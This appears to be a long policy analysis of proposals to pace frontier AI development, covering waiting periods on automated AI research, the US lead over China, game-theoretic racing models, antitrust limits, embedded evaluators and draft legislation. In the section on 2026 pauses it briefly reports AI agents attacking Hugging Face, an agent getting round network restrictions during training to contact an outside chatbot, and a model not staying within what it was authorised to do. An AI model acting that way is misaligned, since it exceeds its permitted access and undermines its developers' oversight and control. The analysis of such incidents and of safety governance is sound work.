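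The wait would delay progress by more than its own length, because it applies again to each generation of models. But it would cause much less delay than a pause, because the lab could keep using its previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the wait in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37.

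Lifland similarly finds that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. His results don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, since both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling. The same modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

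A delay of about four months would fit inside an American lead of six or seven months, but as Gould and Bostock point out, it would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He makes what he considers the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude remain after the feedback takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, even if the lab did no other research during them.

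To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would need to know when a lab finished training a model, whether it was significantly more capable than the last one, and what the staff used it for. The last two are difficult to determine. A lab could make many small upgrades, each too minor to count as significant. Researchers might also use a new model for safety work, which the rule allows, and learn something that improves the next one.

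The Institute for Progress would measure the danger of the research itself. It wants the government's testing centre, CAISI, to work out with the labs and outside experts which automated research would pose severe risks, and to set thresholds in advance. It doesn't propose a number. The information it wants labs to publish suggests what CAISI might look at:

- how much work the lab gives to AI, and how often a person reviews it or steps in
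- how much compute goes to experiments that AI designed, compared with those that people designed
- how far the internal models are ahead of the released ones
- how fast capabilities are growing, and how much of the growth comes from compute, methods, data or distillation.

If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff out of the riskiest research. The lab could instead use those resources to serve customers and build new applications, or to make models safer and protect society from them. Anthropic is already doing something like this with its staff, moving more than 100 people from its capability teams to safety and security, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

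The institute, which for now wants the government only to prepare, expects that progress under the plan could still be much faster than today. Thresholds use up none of the American lead until a lab crosses one. But they depend on information that labs mostly keep secret, as Anthropic's redactions show, and the riskiness of a research programme is harder to check than a date.

### Could China start first with a sixteenth of the compute?

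The Institute for Progress acknowledges that limits enforced only at home might put American labs at a disadvantage. But a 90-day wait would not leave them doing research with worse models than their Chinese competitors have, because their research models would be about three months old, while the best Chinese models are six or seven months behind. The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait, allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to be used for research. American labs could then be working with slightly weaker models than the newest Chinese ones, though on many more chips.

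Suppose the United States went further and stopped automated research altogether, and a Chinese project started it six months before an American one, with an equally good model. Whether the Chinese project could stay ahead depends on how much compute speeds up research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, an American project with 16 times as many chips would be four times as fast and would catch up two months after starting. This holds even if research accelerates as the models improve, because each generation would still take the Chinese project four times as long.

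If 16 times the chips only doubled the speed, catching up would take six months. In the accelerating example above, the Chinese project would stay ahead permanently only if the extra chips made research less than 25% faster. Such a small speedup seems unlikely, since labs keep spending billions of dollars on compute for experiments. It would be more plausible if AI became so good at choosing experiments that small ones were enough.

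The leading American project would take longer to catch up if its compute lead were smaller. If it has only 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival, as Parrack estimates for individual labs, it would need about seven months under the square-root assumption. If a cap also cut its development compute fivefold, it would have less compute for research than the Chinese project and would not catch up. A Chinese national project that pooled several companies' chips would also narrow the American lead in compute.

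The Chinese project would also need a good enough model to start with. If American labs stopped just short of fully automating AI research and kept their best model to themselves, Chinese labs would have little to copy. They might then need closer to a year than six months to reach the same point on their own chips. If they stole the model, they would not have to wait, but they would still be short of chips.

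American labs could respond only if they knew the Chinese project had started, but a lab that automates its research doesn't need to release the results. The Institute for Progress therefore wants American intelligence agencies to watch Chinese labs' executives, research leaders and computer systems for signs of imminent danger. Every month the agencies missed the signs would add to the Chinese head start.

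## Can American labs slow down while they race one another?

No single lab holds the American lead for long. By Epoch AI's count, the top place on its capabilities index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The best American models may be six or seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but their makers are rarely more than a few months ahead of other American labs. A lab that was one month ahead of its nearest rival would lose its place after two months at half speed. If all American labs slowed to half speed, Chinese labs would take about 13 months to catch up, assuming they copied nothing. American labs may therefore be able to slow down together, even though none could do so alone without soon falling behind the others.

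### When a leader can take its time

Economists studied this kind of problem long before AI labs existed. In the 1983 paper *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked why firms compete hard for some patents and hardly at all for others.

In their simplest model, two firms want the same patent and only the first to make the discovery gets anything. The longer a firm has worked on the problem, the likelier it is to solve it in any given month. One firm alone could expect a profit, but if two firms both carried on to the end, each would expect a loss. The firm that started first always has more experience, so it will be the first to reach the point where carrying on pays even against a competitor. The other firm can see that it will have to give up then, so it gives up now to save its money, even if it started only slightly later.

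The second firm has a reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the first. The paper describes two ways this can happen. If research has several stages, the firm that is behind may get lucky and finish the first stage early. If each firm learns of the other's progress only after a delay, the follower can work harder and get ahead before the leader reacts. In both cases, firms that are nearly level compete hard, and a follower drops out only if the leader gets far enough ahead.

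A leader has to hurry if a rival can leapfrog it. If none can, it may work at the speed it would choose without competitors, because it can watch the others and respond if one comes closer.

Every frontier model from 2023 to 2025 was American, but the American labs have overtaken one another every couple of months, so the country has had a lasting lead that no single lab has had. The labs also use their best models internally before anyone outside knows how good they are, so a lab that is behind could overtake the leader without outsiders knowing.

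However, the United States can behave like the leader in the model only if someone can slow all the labs down and speed them up again, and at present nobody has that power.

### How much safety a lead buys

In the patent model, only money is at stake. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) added the possibility of a disaster.

Each team in their model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but if *e* is 1 they consider another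 team's success as bad as a disaster.

The most relevant case is the one in which all the teams know each other's capabilities. Call the top team's lead over the second team Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the winner's AI works with probability *s*. To win instead, it would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and that is also roughly what it could then expect to get. It has no reason to do this as long as

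s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. If it took more precautions, the second team would cut corners to beat it. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster with two teams.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1) | Losing is half as bad (e = 0.5) | Losing is a fifth as bad (e = 0.2) |
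|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The model measures the lead in the same units as safety, so a lead of 1 would be just enough for a team to take full precautions without falling behind a rival that took none. This allows a rough conversion into months. If full precautions delayed a team by a year, the lower end of what Amodei wants, America's 6.5-month lead over China would be 0.54, and a one-month lead between two American labs would be 0.08. With *e* at 1 in both races, the chance of disaster would be 46% in the race with China and 92% in the race between the labs.

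But *e* is probably smaller between American labs. Amodei considers a Chinese lead a grave danger, whereas he would presumably much prefer an OpenAI success to a catastrophe. If *e* were 0.1 between the labs, a lead of one month would allow 83% of full safety, and the chance of disaster would fall to 17%. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always causes a disaster. They do show that a close race need not be reckless if the labs mind losing far less than they mind a disaster.

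Labs may hurry even if they don't care who wins. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the effect of the contest from two other pressures. A company values money now more than money later, and it has too little reason to avoid a disaster because most of the harm would fall on other people. Friendlier relations between the labs would not reduce either pressure.

The risk also depends on the number of labs. With *e* at 1 and capabilities spread at random between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives an average chance of disaster of 67% for two teams and 83% for five, the number of frontier developers in the United States. The chance rises with more teams because the top two are usually closer together in capability.

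Most surprisingly, two teams in their model that knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, would have a 50% chance of disaster instead of 67%. In the patent model, by contrast, the leader benefits from seeing what its rival is doing. The size of the lead helps reconcile these results. A leader that learns it is far ahead can take more precautions, and one that learns a rival is right behind it will take fewer. Better measurements of Chinese models could therefore make it easier for the United States to slow down, while public rankings that put American labs a point or two apart may do some harm. But the labs can't keep an agreement to slow down without some way of checking on one another.

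### What the models leave out

In both models the winner takes everything. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead in the business race but said its lead could be short-lived and the market was unlikely to have only one winner. PitchBook's investor note *Anthropic* (2026) says benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, but the cost of switching suppliers doesn't fade in the same way. Companies have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deep into their systems, so replacing it takes more than choosing a different model.

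PitchBook's half-life is much longer than the seven weeks for which a model usually tops Epoch's index. Customers may not notice a small difference in scores, or may not think it justifies switching. Either way, a lab that falls slightly behind for a few months probably keeps most of its business. Slowing down is therefore less harmful to a lab than models of the race imply, but followers also have no reason to drop out, so a leader can't expect them to stop competing.

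The models also assume a finish line, but AI development has one only if automated research lets the first lab to achieve it pull far ahead of the rest. The labs' beliefs about this may matter more than whether it is true. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published in October before selling its shares, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says Anthropic is asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

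Precautions can also help a company compete, which neither model allows for. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few of these conversations, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages the others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards its own safety standard, which he considers far too low.

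Newer models are closer to what pacing means because they let firms change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes up Amodei's September proposal. In its model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to maximum, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond a safety threshold that rises as safety research advances. When the danger is in a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, since each firm holds back if it expects the other to and races if it expects a race. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing remains possible even if safety advances almost as fast as capabilities can.

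*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models a similar problem as a game with invented payoffs. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. A player who develops unsafely against a safe opponent gets 121.6 points if there is no disaster, so unsafe development has the higher expected score unless the risk of disaster is above about 51%. If both players are unsafe, one who switched back to safe development would get only 5.4 points, so both stay unsafe unless the risk is above 92%. At a risk of 70%, whether both players develop safely or both develop unsafely depends on whether they trust each other.

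If the labs are in a situation like that, persuading each of them that AI is dangerous, which their leaders largely say already, won't be enough to slow them down. Each lab would also need good reason to expect the others to slow down, and secrecy makes that harder to get. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

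### What slowing down cost in 2026

The labs' own pauses are the only direct evidence of what a lab loses by slowing down, and so far the visible losses are small. In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. A few days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for first place on Artificial Analysis's index in early September, so if the pause lowered OpenAI's rank, it did so only briefly.

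OpenAI's revenue doesn't show any damage either. Press reports put it at a yearly rate of over $40 billion in mid-August and nearly $70 billion at the end of September. The second figure comes from unnamed sources, and we can't tell how much OpenAI would have earned without the pause.

The autumn pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got round network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

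By then OpenAI had lost first place. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on Artificial Analysis's index, against 53 for Astra. After reading Anthropic's October filing, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best product and would keep its lead at least until OpenAI's 6.2 models appeared. OpenAI would have been behind for some weeks in any case, since GPT-6.1 Astra was not due until October. It is unclear whether that model would have regained the lead, because outsiders never got to compare it with Opus 5.5. Nobody has published an estimate of OpenAI's lost sales.

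Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking skills. Opus 5.5 came out less than a month later and took first place, so the pause had no visible effect on Anthropic's rank. Its effect on revenue is harder to judge. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second, which was slow growth by its standards. Mowshowitz blames models that customers disliked, problems with how long Fable retains customers' data, and the strength of Astra. The pause is an unlikely cause of the slowdown, because pausing training environments in August would mostly have affected later models.

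Anthropic's longest delay was to the release of Mythos, which it held back from February to June. In October, Amodei wrote on X that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. This is the clearest statement by any lab that caution set it back. But Amodei has the most reason to stress the sacrifice, and he didn't say how many customers or how much money Anthropic lost. Anthropic's staff could also use Mythos during those months, so the company gave up part of its market lead but still benefited from the model in its research.

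The newest delay, Anthropic's postponement of pre-training from November to January, comes closest to pacing. It is at least six weeks long, almost as long as a model usually stays at the top of Epoch's index. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the decision.

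Any harm from this delay will be visible only in 2027, when the model would have come out. Smaller experiments are continuing and will make up part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also had new products to sell in the meantime, since it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its shares rose by about 7% on the day the essay appeared, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay or thought it harmless.

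Tech Trenches makes the more basic objection that outsiders know about the delay only from Anthropic, which claims credit for it. Nobody else saw the original schedule or will see training begin. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus is legally risky. A competitor deciding whether to slow down too would want better proof.

These cases suggest that a lab can stop part of its work for two to six weeks without lasting harm. They offer little evidence about what would happen if a lab worked at half speed for a year. Both companies had finished or nearly finished models to sell, and they paused at about the same time in August, so neither gave the other much chance to get ahead.

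A longer slowdown probably wouldn't bankrupt Anthropic, which had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June. But it has agreed to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, most of which it owes whether or not it uses the chips. If it slowed development, it would need enough customers to keep those chips in use. A cap that applied only to development would therefore suit its finances better than a general halt.

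### Why the labs can't simply agree

The labs could agree to slow down by the same amount at the same time, but such an agreement could be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict trade, for example by limiting what they produce, and a shared schedule for holding back better models looks a lot like that. Arguing that the agreement is for safety may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

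Amodei therefore wants government help with this step, but the law already allows each lab to slow down on its own and publish its safety research. The labs may also all ask Congress for a rule that binds them. Agreeing on common safety tests would also be easier to defend in court than agreeing on a common pace of development.

Without an agreement, each lab's decision to slow down depends partly on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

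The model by Armstrong and colleagues would predict this, since the precautions a leader takes there depend on how far ahead it is. The rule also fails in the most dangerous case. If five labs are level and each will pause only when it has a clear lead, none will pause, however bad their safeguards are. The change was at least candid, since a promise to pause whatever the consequences might not have lasted the first time a competitor was about to pull ahead.

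Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the prospectus. Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators even if its rivals don't, but it says other pacing measures must apply to the whole industry. In June, according to Tech Trenches, it pledged to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival will always refuse. Anthropic has since delayed its next model without waiting for anyone else, so it has behaved better than that remark suggests.

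Even labs that say they agree on slowing down may mean different things by it. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would delay releases but give his competitors no reason to work more slowly.

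### Evaluators inside the labs

To slow down together, each lab needs to be able to check that the others are slowing down too, without learning their secrets. Evaluators embedded in the labs could do the checking. For example, an evaluator who knew a lab's training schedule could confirm that a run had started in January. According to *Шефът на "Антропик": Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, Amodei wants evaluators to be free to publish their main findings on risks and incidents, and on what access they received, without the company editing them. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman has promised that OpenAI will do the same.

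Amodei compares evaluators inside AI labs to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the government requires bank supervisors and can impose enormous fines, whereas a lab that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave. He also thinks money would compromise the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so he expects evaluators earning a fifth of that to eventually apply for one. If the people who finance Anthropic paid them more, they would no longer be independent. Karpf expects the relationship to resemble the one between Enron and its accountants, Arthur Andersen.

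The first results are mixed. According to Mowshowitz, the labs are letting evaluators in but withholding some of what employees can see to protect their intellectual property. However, METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August report, which one would not expect from a captured auditor, although Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

Very few people could do the job, too. ChinaTalk says METR has a "monopoly on trust". In the same discussion, Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier. If he is right, evaluators could check an agreement about starting dates or numbers of chips much more easily than one about how fast capabilities may grow.

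### The White House Accord and a possible law

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to press reports, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei says it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators.

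Its main strength is that all five American frontier developers signed it, so none of them has to adopt these measures alone. But controls, auditors and committees don't limit how fast a company builds better models, and they might even lead it to build them faster. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research favours pacing, but so does greater danger. If better controls made each new model less likely to cause a disaster, the labs would have less reason to hold back.

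With a law, the labs would not have to make an agreement with one another, and none would fall behind by obeying, as long as the others obeyed too. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his November essay proposes legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on automated research, and pacing in general.

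UA.News reports that labs would assess the risks of a new model before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the regulator could block the release of any that were too dangerous. States could pass stricter rules of their own in most areas, and a company that followed the law could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness.

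Companies could easily get around some of this. Mowshowitz doubts that any requirement for risk reports could stop a reluctant company from gaming it. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually uses. A rule about when training may start is harder to satisfy with paperwork.

There is no bill yet for the speed limit. Tech Trenches, citing Politico, reports that the draft Anthropic was showing congressional staff in the autumn was much weaker than the essay. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. After it leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would update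 the part about state law. The essay, published six weeks later, opposed broad limits on the states. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or it may have written the draft to match what it thought Congress would pass.

In the meantime, Anthropic has taken some steps voluntarily. Besides its 14-day wait and moving staff to safety work, it now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 security weaknesses. These security measures are useful, but they also protect the company's most valuable property, so a purely selfish lab might have taken them too. The 14-day wait is a better test of whether Anthropic will give something up. But nobody has said who checks that it waits, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt.

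On the same day that Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI published a statement calling for limits on how much smarter than people AI should become. OpenAI also asked every frontier lab to give up superintelligence if the alternative was losing control. The statement gave no threshold or date, so competitors couldn't tell from it whether OpenAI was working more slowly.

### Would pacing rules favour the leaders?

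Critics suspect that the leading labs want rules because the rules would protect them. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they hindered the company. Nathan Leamer, head of the lobby group Build American AI, is harsher. In The Daily Wire's *The High-Stakes AI Race Between The World's Global Superpowers*, he accused Anthropic of using real dangers to justify regulation that would cement its dominance. He was responding to an earlier Anthropic paper, on competition with China.

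The economic part of this argument is sound for costs that don't depend on a company's size. Scott Alexander assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million to test its models. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025, so the same sum would have added about a third of one per cent to its computing bill. For a start-up that spent $250 million, it would have added 10%. Tech Trenches points out that a company that has just raised $81 billion can bear such costs far more easily than one still trying to reach the frontier.

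Part of Amodei's reply is that the law would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, so a small company would be exempt until it came close. A waiting period would also slow the leader more than the labs behind it. If only models that advance the frontier have to wait, a lab several months behind can keep working while the leader can't use its best new model for research for 60 to 90 days, which is longer than a model usually stays in first place. The effect depends on how the law defines "near", because if the second and third labs also have to wait, they can't use that time to catch up.

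Critics can point to Amodei's statement that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that slowed every lab equally would keep them in their present order. But that order has been changing every couple of months, and Congress is slow, so Anthropic can't know whether it will be first or fourth when a law takes effect. It therefore has much less reason to write rules that favour the leader than if its lead were secure. The critics' case is strongest on newcomers, because the five existing labs can be surer of gaining as a group at newcomers' expense.

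## How large a lead would be enough?

Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. If China makes all its own progress, that would require a US lead of 12 to 24 months, roughly two to four times the current one. If Chinese labs depend on American progress as heavily as the Institute for Progress's estimate implies, they would slow down too, and a lead of 6 to 12 months would be enough. Today's lead of 6 or 7 months is at the bottom of that range. People who want the lead for other purposes need a different amount of time, and some people in Washington may not consider any lead large enough.

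### What the lead is for

Anthropic's paper of May 2026 also mentions 12 to 24 months, but as the lead that tighter export controls and an end to distillation might secure. The paper calls a lead of that size by 2028 "enormously advantageous". It doesn't claim that a smaller lead would be too small, or that American labs could slow down once they had this one, so it is a mistake to quote the range as a threshold.

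Sacks's six to nine months is a different kind of figure, his estimate of the lead in June. He concluded that every month counts, so he evidently thinks the US has no time to spare, but we can't tell from that remark how long a lead he would consider enough.

Anthropic wants a US lead for several reasons, but none of them determines how many months long it should be. It thinks the leading country will shape the rules for AI and get better terms from its rivals. It also worries that in a close race, companies would release models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate.

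For military uses, we can estimate at least roughly how large a lead would be enough. Anthropic says a government could put a new AI capability into the field within weeks. Kahl and Mitre complain that the Pentagon buys slowly, which suggests that it takes much longer. If the Pentagon needs a year and the Chinese army needs two months, the US would need a ten-month lead just to field a capability at the same time as China. Cutting six months from the Pentagon's delay would help as much as adding six months to the lead, and it wouldn't require a better model.

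For defence against hacking, the lead has to last long enough to find the holes in important software, write the fixes and get them to users. Better models shorten the first two steps. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month with Mythos Preview as in an average month of 2025. But getting the fixes to users can still take too long, as the Epoch researchers' attacks on Firefox showed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless calls the American labs' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

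### Would any number satisfy Washington?

Qian argues that better measurements won't settle how large a lead the United States needs, because people decide that mostly by how threatened they feel. She points out that the Epoch Capabilities Index has consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet people keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She thinks many of them are still reacting to the shock that DeepSeek caused in January 2025. In Washington, the implicit answer to how large a lead would be enough was "the larger, the better".

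Qian calls the arguments that sustain this fear the "but China" bundle. Some are about the talent, electricity and data that go into AI, and her replies to those are convincing for a short slowdown. Others are about selling AI, spreading open-weight models and using AI throughout the economy. According to these arguments, America is good at the frontier and China is good at something else, so a slowdown would take away America's only advantage. A bigger lead at the frontier can't answer these arguments, because China will still be good at the other thing. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

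Trump and Sacks seem to fit her account. Trump thinks the lead is much bigger than Sacks does, yet both oppose restrictions. If the size of the lead mattered much to them, Trump would probably be more willing to give some of it up. But both may dislike regulation, in which case fear of China doesn't explain their position either.

Amodei seems to fit Qian's description only partly. He wants the lead to be "as large as possible", but he also wants to start slowing down now, and Anthropic put off training its next model while the American lead was six or seven months. So people who fear China don't always wait for a bigger lead before slowing down.

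Wanting a margin for error can also be reasonable. Estimates of the lead run from about four months to nine, so a careful official might plan around the lowest, keep a few months in reserve, and still be able to say how large a lead would be enough. But a larger lead doesn't protect against theft, because a thief who steals the best American model wipes out a lead of 24 months as easily as one of six. Someone who worries mainly about theft should ask for better security.

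Qian would be wrong about anyone who named a sufficient lead and then accepted a slowdown once the United States reached it. A rule fixed in advance would make people name the number. Suppose Congress told labs to work at half speed whenever the lead was above four months, and at full speed otherwise. If the lead started at 6.5 months and an independent rival moved at the same full speed, American labs could work at half speed for five months. That would delay the frontier by two and a half months and reduce the lead to four months, where it would stay until something widened it.

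The rule would allow a much longer slowdown if American labs could move faster than Chinese ones. If their full speed were 1.4 times China's, they could work at about 70% of full speed indefinitely and keep their four-month lead.

The choice of index could matter more than the choice of a four-month threshold. When Kimi K3 came out in July, it was more than four months behind on Epoch's index but less than two on Artificial Analysis's. A rule based on Epoch's index would have kept American labs at half speed, while one based on Artificial Analysis's would have returned them to full speed that day. Averaging the gap over several months would reduce the effect of a single launch.

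Both sides could also manipulate a rule based on released models. An American lab that wanted the slowdown to end could hold back its best model so that the gap looked smaller than it was, though evaluators inside the American labs would notice. Beijing could hide a strong model to prolong the American slowdown, and only intelligence agencies would have much chance of detecting it.

A rule wouldn't get rid of the fear that Qian describes. People would argue about the four months instead, and Congress could raise the number the week after an impressive Chinese launch. But it would have to vote to do so, and everybody could see that the requirement had changed.

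### Widening the lead first

Qian lists the usual proposals for a bigger lead as more export controls, stronger measures against distillation, and pushing American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement. Pushing AI forward works against pacing. Suppose American labs work at one and a half times their normal speed for a year, gain six months on China, and then stop for six months. After 18 months they have made 18 months of progress, the same as if they had never changed speed. They have only moved the pause to a later stage, when researchers have more capable models to study but mistakes are more dangerous.

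Chip controls avoid this problem because they slow China instead, but they may also make China less willing to cooperate. A small test came on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced its limits on remote access to chips. The next day China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Two days later Xi met Trump in Shenzhen and said the two countries should manage the differences they can't yet resolve and prevent escalation. China's account of the meeting didn't mention chips.

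So the new controls didn't stop the leaders from talking, but neither side gave up much in Shenzhen. China may be less willing to cooperate if the US asks it to accept a burdensome limit while restricting its access to chips. Diplomacy can also weaken the controls. American media report that Trump has put off tougher ones, and he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

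Anthropic believes a large lead would make cooperation easier, because China would have more reason to listen. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gives this view some support in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation. If China fell much further behind, it might see less point in racing.

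A lead helps in bargaining only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. The United States could offer China chips in return for limits that inspectors can check, but it can't do that while trying to make its lead as large as possible. Trump has suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years. In HeadTopics' account, he had in mind a time when the chips would no longer be the most advanced, and he didn't mention safety.

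A country that is far behind may also refuse an agreement that would keep it there. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It agreed to limit its missiles in 1972, when the two countries were roughly level. These are only two cases, but they are a reason to doubt that a larger lead always makes agreement easier.

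The racing model by Armstrong and colleagues can show how the two effects might compare. In it, a leader can take full precautions and still win if its lead is at least the delay those precautions cause multiplied by the enmity between the teams. The model gives both teams the same enmity. But the follower decides whether to cut corners and win, so its enmity determines how large a lead is enough.

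Suppose full precautions take a year and Beijing considers an American victory half as bad as a disaster. The United States then needs a lead of six months, which it has. Now suppose new chip controls widen the lead to nine months but also convince Beijing that an American victory would be *as* bad as a disaster. The United States then needs 12 months, so it is worse off. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much chip controls affect Beijing's fears. Qian's argument concerns American fear of China, but in this model Chinese fear of America matters at least as much.

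### Would China slow down too?

In public, Chinese leaders say they want to keep AI under control and share it widely, but they say less about slowing it down. Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In September the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called talks with Washington an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

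In July Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) adds that he has proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. If America and China slowed down equally, America would stay ahead, which is the kind of inequality Xi complains about. He would probably want something in return for slowing down, such as better access to chips.

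Trump rejects the international part. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. But that same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant that each country should make its own.

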